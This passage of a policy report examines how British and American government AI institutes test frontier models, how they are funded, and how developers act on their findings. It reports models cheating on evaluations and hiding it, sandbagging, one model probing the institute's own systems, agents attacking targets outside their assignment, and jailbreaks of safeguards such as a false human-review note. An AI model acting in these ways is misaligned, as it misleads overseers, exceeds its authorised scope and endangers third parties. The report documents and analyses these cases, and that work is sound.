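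The UK institute carried out a similar study in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its stated rules, whether or not the model succeeds and without assuming intent to deceive. Every model tested attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 per cent. That rate cannot be compared with the American ones, which count only successful attempts.

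In the most serious case, testers had accidentally set the model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the institute concluded that the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

Asking a model whether it cheated was unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to prohibited actions and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable, since it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

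The UK institute's staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes to check for cheating. To the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes undetected cheating. That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to spot cheating, and the reviews slow down testing. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A government team with a week before a launch may not have time to sort genuine successes from false ones.

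### Models that recognise a test

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test could also hold back and look less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. Or it might behave more carefully than it would with an ordinary user. In either case, testers could record a reassuring result that would not hold after release.

Test environments can reveal more than their designers expect. In April 2026 the UK institute reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Staff had tried to hide identifying details, but the agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment involved only one agent and did not establish that it would behave differently in a test, but it showed that an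 agent could have the information to do so.

The institute has also tested ways to detect models that deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". In an exercise it published in December 2025, one team altered some models to sandbag, and another team tried ten methods but could not reliably identify them. Training a model further on a correct example was the most promising way to recover its hidden abilities. But this also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been. The method also requires a developer to let testers retrain its model, which is much more access than they need to ask it questions.

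Tests of how a model chooses to behave are especially hard to interpret if the model can recognise that it is being tested. In September 2026 the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that recognised the simulation might attack because it considered the attack harmless, and the test would overstate the danger. It might also behave well because it knew it was being observed, and the test would understate the danger. Testers cannot correct the score unless they know which happened.

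### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot was due to make its weights available.

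*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combined the UK institute's simulated network with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on weaknesses in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

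On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the network once in ten attempts. If it were as good as the model that succeeded 7 times in 10, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

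The two institutes also estimated each model's overall hacking ability on a common scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Gaining 400 points would raise a 10 per cent chance of success to 53 per cent. Kimi K3's estimate has an unusually wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates draw on more tasks and a broader range of skills. The way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited which tests the institutes could run. A government that wants results before a model's weights are released has to work with the access available at the time.

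The overall ranking is convincing because both tests support it. The joint publication also committed the two governments to the same figures and caveats, so a company or minister could not pick the more convenient of two national assessments.

### Joint exercises and common standards

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has tried to spread this kind of cooperation to more countries. Its members ran joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published a third in July 2025. Nine of the network's ten founding members took part in the third. The United States did not, although the US centre hosted the network's meeting in San Diego that December.

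The third exercise covered AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that it was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models, and they do not name the models. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The European AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

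For the fraud and leakage tests, the participants assembled 158 tasks, half on each risk, mostly from public collections. They translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and had native speakers check the translations. Two models attempted the tasks with simulated tools, so an agent could do no real harm by sending someone's bank details to a stranger. Two other models graded the results, and then people graded them again.

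Scoring was harder than counting refusals. For example, an agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data elsewhere. It passed if it ignored the instruction, but failed if it refused the user's harmless request. Seah and colleagues measured how often the grading models disagreed with people about whether an agent had passed. This comparison was especially important for the smaller grading model, whose developer claimed support only for English. An institute that used it to grade Telugu answers without human checks could mistake a language problem for a safety problem.

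The network has since turned some of its experience into written guidance. After the San Diego meeting, CAISI (2026) reported a preliminary consensus that reflected many of CAISI's own practices, and promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network. Britain became the network's coordinator for 2026. AISI (2026) reports that members completed their first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul that July.

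The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep versions of their code, record the model, prompts and settings they used, and check the detailed results for errors. Those practices would have revealed the difference in internet access on SWE-bench Verified much sooner. But the guidance covers only automated evaluations that use existing tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* notes that the guidance leaves out agents, expert attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people. The network's members have therefore agreed on written standards only for the most basic kind of evaluation.

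## What encourages deep evaluation and what discourages it

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers should look at every step an agent takes, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Reading every step takes time, and so do trials with people and expert attacks on safeguards. Whether an institute does this slower work depends largely on the ministers it serves, its funders, its researchers and the companies whose models it tests.

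### Ministers and senior officials

Ministers often need an answer before a launch or a vote, in a form they can repeat in an interview. An institute that wants to please them will favour single numbers, rankings and quick reactions to new models. Ministers can also change its priorities while a test is still being built.

The US centre has received mixed signals about its priorities. Early in 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told members of Congress that it should focus on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Mythos Preview then alarmed the White House, and in July Kratsios told members that the centre needed resources for "the important work of testing and evaluation", FedScoop reported. Both tasks are part of the centre's mission, but a small team that moved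 its engineers to standards work in the spring would have had to move them back to testing in the summer.

The centre must also satisfy several senior officials, each of whom can make urgent requests. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him, according to a Commerce official cited by CNA. Some observers told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings. More money would make deep work easier, but more urgent requests would leave less time for it.

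The British evidence is more encouraging. In February 2025, ministers narrowed the UK institute's mission to a list of security risks that did not include political persuasion. The institute still published its large persuasion trial ten months later. Much of the work may have predated the change, but ministers let a long study finish. Deep tests can also produce quotable results, as when the institute got its "3 of 10" result from a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

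### Money by the year

Congress funds the US centre one fiscal year at a time, and the money can arrive late. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but President Trump did not sign the funding law until 23 January, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Under a stopgap, agencies normally keep spending at the previous year's rate and cannot start new programmes.

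A manager who learns the budget nearly four months into the year has reason to buy existing tests and sign short contracts. The UK institute's four-year plan makes it easier to start two-year projects such as a defended cyber range. The US centre has partly worked around late budgets by having Scale AI develop the DualChem question set under a research agreement.

The wording of the American budget also matters. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the congressional instructions for 2026, which gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement but gave the centre "up to" $10 million, with no guaranteed minimum. The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, although the models it tests had become far more capable.

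Test builders also have to keep replacing their tests. IFP, the think tank campaigning for a larger centre, assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other work. The UK institute's expert-level hacking challenges lost most of their difficulty within about a year. If tests in other fields become easy as quickly, the centre will need its builders permanently and IFP's estimate may be too low.

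### The American funding debate

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, believes the centre needs "closer to $100 million a year". He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used that figure in a draft law they released on 4 June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Three weeks later, the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's separate bill for the centre, H.R. 9363, with $20 million a year.

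According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

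| Proposal for the US centre | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's funding for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Law |
| H.R. 9363 | $20m, 2027–2032 | Approved in committee |
| IFP's limited centre | $26m | Estimate |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27m | Before Congress |
| IFP's fully equipped centre | $84m | Estimate |
| Great American AI Act | $100m, 2027–2029 | Draft, later split into separate bills |

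Most of these figures are amounts that the bills would only authorise. Authorising spending means approving its purpose and amount, but the centre can spend nothing until Congress also appropriates the money. Although H.R. 9363 is meant to strengthen the centre, it would authorise $7 million less than the administration has requested for 2027.

IFP puts the cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would pay for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. Much of the rest would go to support staff, contracts, computing and work with industry and other countries. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget, but that comparison is not very useful because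 testing a model costs about the same whichever government pays.

NIST could also move money from its other work. IFP puts NIST's main research account at about $1.1 billion and considers roughly 70 per cent of that flexible. But the administration wants to cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, according to *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Much of the difference is earmarks, projects chosen by individual members of Congress. Without them, the request would still cut the budget by about 28 per cent, and the House panel's alternative would cut it by about 14 per cent. Congress has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. If Congress accepts this one, the centre would be competing for money with laboratories whose funding was already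 being cut.

### Putting the centre into law

Obernolte wants a statute mainly for continuity. He told the hearing in early 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, since the centre's work had stayed much the same under Biden and Trump. A statute could encourage managers to begin longer studies, although Congress would still set the funding each year.

Neither of the two main bills has become law. H.R. 9363 would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it. In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a bill on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version cleared committee in 2024.

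The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would leave the centre advisory, with no new enforcement authority. The centre could assess AI systems only with public information or information that companies volunteered. It would also have 17 functions. Besides testing models, it would have to examine weaknesses in the hardware supply chain, study how the government could use AI against fraud and keep a list of occupations that need more training. A team with $10 million or $20 million could easily end up doing all 17 superficially.

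The Senate bill would let a company decide which of its material was confidential, and only the company and the centre could then see that material. This might persuade developers to share more, which would help testers test more deeply. Read literally, the bill would also stop the centre from showing the material to specialists elsewhere in government, who now help with some of its tests.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills the science committee had approved had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine the parts of his package into one bill for a vote in December. Unpassed bills lapse in January, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on the FRONTIER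 Act, the part of the package with safety rules for developers. The partnership behind the centre's bill may therefore be weakening, but Lofgren's support for the $100 million amendment suggests that a Democratic House might offer the centre more money.

### What researchers want

Researchers build their reputations on new findings. This should favour deep evaluation, since a journal is more likely to accept a large trial or a new way to catch cheating models than another run of a familiar question set. The UK institute's record fits this. It published its persuasion trial in *Science*, and its staff have written about sandbagging, transcript analysis and automated jailbreaks.

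The same ambition can make necessary routine work unattractive, such as repairing old tests, repeating them on each new model and timing human experts on long tasks. The UK institute has timed few people on its longest hacking tasks. Cost is probably the main reason, because each attempt can occupy an expert for a day or more, but researchers also get little credit for filling such gaps. Recruits on two-year appointments have even less reason to do this work, since they will want a finished paper before looking for their next job.

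Researchers get even less public credit for classified work. The US centre has now stopped publishing its research altogether, according to the Associated Press. This gives specialists who want a public record of good work less reason to join or stay, even if the centre's private evaluations are excellent.

### Developers and the evaluators they prefer

A developer that wants to launch on time will give testers little time. This favours automated tests and practically rules out a trial that must recruit hundreds of people. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra only about a week before OpenAI began to release it.

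Some deep evaluation can be done within a week. The UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak within hours, even on a well-defended model. Developers also benefit from such work. After release, testers can take as long as they like with whatever access they still have, but by then the public is using the model.

Developers can also choose other evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms, but according to the Associated Press, the companies can limit those firms' access or drop them. A firm that fears losing a client has a reason not to ask for more time than the client wants to give. If developers choose evaluators for convenience, a government institute may feel pressure to shorten its own tests. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have if companies hired their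 own evaluators.

In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that outside testers could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using assessors at federally funded research centres, which have the clearances and do not need developers' money. Competition can improve testing when the results are public. METR and the UK institute both measure the length of tasks that models can complete, so each can notice if the other's figures look wrong.

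Developers' own teams are harder to compete with because they have the model's weights, its training history and months to study it. A government team that repeats their tests in a week will add little beyond independence. This should push institutes towards work that companies can't or won't do, such as tests based on classified knowledge and comparisons between companies. When IFP estimated the cost of the US centre, it likewise assigned few staff to testing general abilities because it thought industry already did that well.

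### Paying for models and computing power

Institutes can also become dependent on developers for use of the models themselves. Companies usually charge by the token, and some give researchers free credits. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated network, can use up to a billion tokens. That would cost $10,000 at an assumed average price of $10 per million, which either institute could afford. IFP's plan for an $84 million centre implies about $5.7 million a year for computing.

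An institute that pays the standard price for a released model can keep testing it after a dispute with the developer. An institute that relies on free credits from the developer may have to stop, and its staff may hesitate to run an expensive test that the developer would dislike.

However much money an institute has, it cannot buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere, because only the developer can supply it. To use a billion tokens in five days, testers need about 2,300 tokens a second around the clock. If the developer sets a lower limit, the test will be shallower, even if the only reason for the limit is that its computers are busy. An institute could reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer on a minimum speed as well as the number of days.

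### Promoting an industry and measuring it

NIST "promotes U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. In much of NIST's work, helping industry is compatible with measuring accurately. A manufacturer benefits if everyone agrees on how to measure the strength of steel, and it gains nothing from inaccurate measurements.

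The aims can conflict when NIST's staff test a named company's product. If the centre found that an American model was easier to misuse than a Chinese one, the finding would help the public but could hurt a company whose success the Commerce Department exists to promote. The Senate bill would bring the centre closer to industry by giving it the mission of helping the private sector and government agencies develop voluntary practices. IFP supports another bill, the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to let companies help pay for some of the centre's activities. IFP wants Congress to keep funding the core work, but even money for fellowships could make the centre reluctant to offend a donor.

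The centre has published comparisons of DeepSeek and other Chinese models with American ones, while its results on unreleased American models mostly stay private. This could look like bias, but the Chinese models were open-weight, so publishing put no access agreement at risk. The centre has also criticised American models, including three from OpenAI that it named in its study of cheating.

The UK institute's parent department also promotes the technology industry, and in 2025 Britain signed memoranda with developers that covered public services as well as testing. The institute has still published embarrassing results, such as those on Anthropic's Mythos 5. This may be easier because Britain has no domestic equivalent of the leading American developers to protect, although it wants those American companies to invest in the country.

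### Whether weakness produces rigour

On one view, advisory institutes have to be technically excellent because their influence depends entirely on their credibility. They have to persuade developers and ministers, who could stop listening after a serious mistake. Developers are especially hard to persuade because they know their own models and can spot a badly designed test.

Both institutes check their work more carefully than any law requires, as their searches for cheating show. But good work does not guarantee access, and a better test would not have gotten the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1. An institute that depends on goodwill may also decide it is safer to be agreeable than thorough.

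Sceptics expect shallow tests to survive at institutes without enforcement powers because nobody faces consequences when the tests are wrong. If a regulator takes a product off the market, the company's lawyers will examine every step of the evidence, but an advisory score gets no such scrutiny. The difference in internet access on SWE-bench Verified came to light only because the US centre's own researchers noticed it. In a court case over a withdrawn model, the company's experts would have had a strong incentive to find it sooner.

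Legal consequences can also encourage shallow testing. Under the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill would solve the problem of access, but it would give officials good reason to choose tests they were sure to finish in time, such as a question set rather than a long trial with people.

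Outside scrutiny probably matters more for rigour than legal power. When an institute publishes its method, or tests a model that anyone can download, other researchers can repeat the work and expose mistakes, so even an institute without legal power has a reason to be careful. It has less reason when only officials and the developer see its results. The US centre's silence since the summer is therefore a bad sign for its rigour as well as its openness.

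The UK institute has published more deep evaluation than the US centre. Its work covers every kind, from long simulated attacks to studies of how a result arose, while the US centre's best-known deep work is its analysis of cheating. The US centre is smaller and may have chosen breadth over depth. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, and the UK institute has tested more than 30 models, but these counts are not directly comparable because one model can need several evaluations.

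Neither institute has enforcement powers, so the lack of them cannot explain this difference. The UK institute has about eight times the US centre's regular appropriation, a much larger staff and steadier leadership. Some American work is classified and may be deeper than anything the centre has published. With only two institutes and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference matters.

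A larger budget would help show whether the American centre stopped publishing long studies because of money or politics. If Congress grants the $27 million, nearly three times the centre's present appropriation, and the long studies resume, lack of money was probably a large part of the problem. If the centre gets the money and still doesn't publish them, politics becomes the more likely explanation.

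## What developers do with findings and recommendations

In the summer of 2025, testers at the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them. A year later, the UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment. OpenAI published that finding in the model's system card and released the model the same day.

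### Four grades of uptake

A developer's responses to a finding fall into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- Acknowledgement: the developer confirms the finding in public, usually in a system card.
- Repair: it fixes the specific flaw.
- Release change: it delays a model, restricts who can use it or removes a feature.
- Policy change: it alters a lasting rule, such as the tests that every later model must pass before release.

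When a developer only acknowledges a finding, the product stays the same, so the response barely counts as uptake. But the acknowledgement puts the finding on record, so a journalist or minister can later ask what the company did about it. Fixing the product protects its current users, although the same weakness may return in the next model. Only a change in the developer's policy affects models that the institute never tests.

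The strongest response to a finding is not always the right one, because a company that can fix a small flaw in a day has no reason to hold back the whole product.

### The repairs of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. These accounts are still the most detailed public evidence that testing by an advisory institute makes products safer.

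OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how US testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers had learned how the product worked through early access, and they later attacked the released version. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but then found they could get past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

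The UK institute's work with OpenAI took longer. From May to August 2025, it tried to defeat the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. OpenAI does not say how many led to no change.

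According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

The dozen reports can't be counted as a dozen prevented attacks, however, because the testers had help that outside attackers would not. They could read OpenAI's internal rules and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The company acknowledges that outsiders would have had much more trouble finding some of the same failures. Some extra help was still reasonable, since the institute had only about three months to look for weaknesses and attackers have years.

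Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both institutes tested several versions, including some that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Testers got past an early version with a false note that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

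That redesign goes beyond a repair because it also benefits later models with the same safeguards, but it does not commit Anthropic to any rule about what it will release. Anthropic also says the institutes helped it think about what evidence it needs and how it should monitor models in use. This could amount to a policy change, although the company does not name any policy it changed. It also does not say when it made the repairs or separate the British contribution from the American one.

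Both institutes endorsed these accounts. NIST wrote that the companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of the US centre's work, and AISI said it was pleased that they had shared what they learned. Both referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so the endorsements add little independent evidence. The companies and the institutes also had an interest in reporting success. Even so, a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product, and the accounts are specific enough to be believable.

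### GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, developers began regularly reporting the institutes' findings in system cards. A list of vulnerabilities, like those in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, shows only that the developer acknowledges the findings, unless it also includes what the developer did about each one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, summarises the UK institute's tests of how the model chooses to behave. In one test, the institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the institute made it clearer that the internet was off limits, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Language models simulated the outside systems, so the attacks harmed nobody.

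The institute published its own report on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It is unclear why Astra's figure is more than twice the one in the system card, though the two may come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting. Neither is an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the institute chose a situation likely to provoke the behaviour and switched off the safeguards meant to block it.

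OpenAI knew about the problem by 3 September, because it published the finding that day. The institute had tested the model only about a week before, so the company probably had the result for a few days at most before the release. The public therefore learned more from the 28 September report than OpenAI did.

The report gave the public a comparison with older models that was missing from OpenAI's system card. The card's section on the institute's tests contains no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because the institute had not finished testing Sol by then. Yet at the top of the same card, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own test, Sol mounted a substantial attack on forbidden targets in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. If the card had included the institute's comparison, readers would have seen that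 the institute's test had the opposite result.

Both results could be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI planted two vulnerable services close to the exercise, whereas the institute's simulation offered targets across the internet. A model may have learned to leave one kind of forbidden target alone without learning a general rule. OpenAI cautions that its test gives limited evidence about other tasks.

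*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI left the institute's finding out of its launch announcement. Many more people read an announcement than a system card, so where a developer acknowledges a finding affects how much the acknowledgement matters.

In the card's section on the institute's tests, OpenAI lists no change to the model or its safeguards. Elsewhere in the card, it does link findings to fixes. For example, it found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them. It also introduced a system that reviews Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when the model seems to exceed its instructions. This system addresses the danger that the institute measured, but OpenAI attributes the design to its experience of using Astra inside the company.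 OpenAI is also very unlikely to have built the system in the week between the institute's test and the release.

The card's change log shows no later response either. On 9 September OpenAI revised the alignment section to stress that a lack of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable. This caution is sensible given the institute's result, but OpenAI did not mention the institute as a reason for it. On 29 September, the day after the institute's report appeared, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The public record therefore shows only that OpenAI acknowledged the finding.

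OpenAI had reasonable grounds for going ahead. A clearer instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour, and the company's standard safeguards are designed to block it. Astra often requested permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which a person might also have taken as a yes. The model also frequently considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real network.

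The arguments for more caution are about as strong. Users will not always remember to list what is off limits. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before its monitoring system intervenes. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then attacked real targets. OpenAI could have addressed these points in a paragraph next to the institute's finding. Because it did not, outsiders cannot tell whether the company considered the result and judged it tolerable or published it without considering it.

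The system card also shows how hard it is to trace influence. The institute's tests suggested that the length of tasks Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This worries OpenAI, whose monitors depend partly on reading that reasoning. The company says it has no current plans to offer a version of Astra that skips the reasoning. That decision is consistent with the institute's results, but OpenAI had similar results of its own and does not say that either set influenced it.

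### Other findings of 2026

OpenAI also acknowledged GPT-5.6 Sol's actions during a July security incident at the UK's AISI, when AI agents in a routine test acted against real people and organisations. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs overall. According to OpenAI, Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, which it identified as a possible contributing cause.

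The institute made the clearest changes after that incident. It tightened its security and drew on real cases of such attacks when it designed the Astra test. An institute can therefore use a failed test to improve the next one, even if the developer changes nothing.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published a more alarming result. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no planted route to the target. But it also had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended.

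GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks by then. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, includes OpenAI's reply that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against risky requests and required extra security checks for wider access. This does not contradict the finding, since the institute had disabled the safeguards on purpose. OpenAI did not say that it had added any of these protections because of the test, and it is unclear when the company received the results.

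The National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber defence, responded more firmly than the developer by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments at once. An institute can reduce the harm a model might do by warning potential victims, whatever the developer decides.

| Finding | What changed | How fast | Who says so | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
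| US centre, 2025: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed both | Within one business day | OpenAI | Repair |
| UK institute, 2025: more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Fixes to products, enforcement and classifiers after some of the reports | During a campaign from May to August | OpenAI | Repair |
| Both institutes, 2025: weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers | Patches and a redesign of the safeguards | Not stated | Anthropic | Repair, with lasting effects |
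| UK institute, July 2026: two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol | No change by OpenAI identified | Not applicable | OpenAI | Acknowledgement |
| UK institute, August 2026: GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its assignment | OpenAI included the finding in the system card | About a week after the test | OpenAI | Acknowledgement |
| UK institute, December 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of a protected network | OpenAI pointed to safeguards already in place | On publication | TRT Haber | Acknowledgement |

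### Delayed releases

None of these findings demonstrably delayed a release. Developers did postpone models in 2026, but in the best-known cases they gave other reasons.

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The UK institute published its report on the model's predecessor the same day, and both the decision and the report concerned unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had known of the institute's finding for more than three weeks, so the finding may have strengthened the researchers' case, but there is no public evidence that it did.

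In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company was postponing pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. There was no finished model for an institute to test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes the delay as proactive and does not credit any institute.

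Anthropic had also held back the general release of some advanced models. Amodei said they had not met the standards the company considered necessary, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. An institute's tests could have contributed to that judgement, but Anthropic has not said so.

Another release change, the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, had a different source. OpenAI limited access to the model's more advanced hacking abilities after rating Astra Critical on its own risk scale. It supported that decision with its own tests and, in the system card, with results from Irregular, a private security company. The institutes' work on Astra's hacking abilities may have confirmed the decision, but OpenAI did not base its public justification on that work.

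Repairs are probably more common partly because they take less work. A company can update a classifier on its own computers without changing the model. To make a model less likely to exceed its instructions, the company may have to train it further and repeat its safety tests. This would explain why OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day but only acknowledged the finding about Astra.

Timing also matters, because an institute that tests a model in the week before launch reports any flaws when a delay is most expensive. It also often tests with safeguards off, so the company can reply that customers will never use the model in that state. The British campaign of 2025 avoided both problems. It began about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, was not tied to a single launch, and covered the complete product with its safeguards. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work of this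 kind can be more valuable than one-off tests before release, and Anthropic reached a similar view.

### General guidance

Institutes also advise the whole industry. This advice is easier to ignore than a report of a specific flaw, because no single company has to respond to it.

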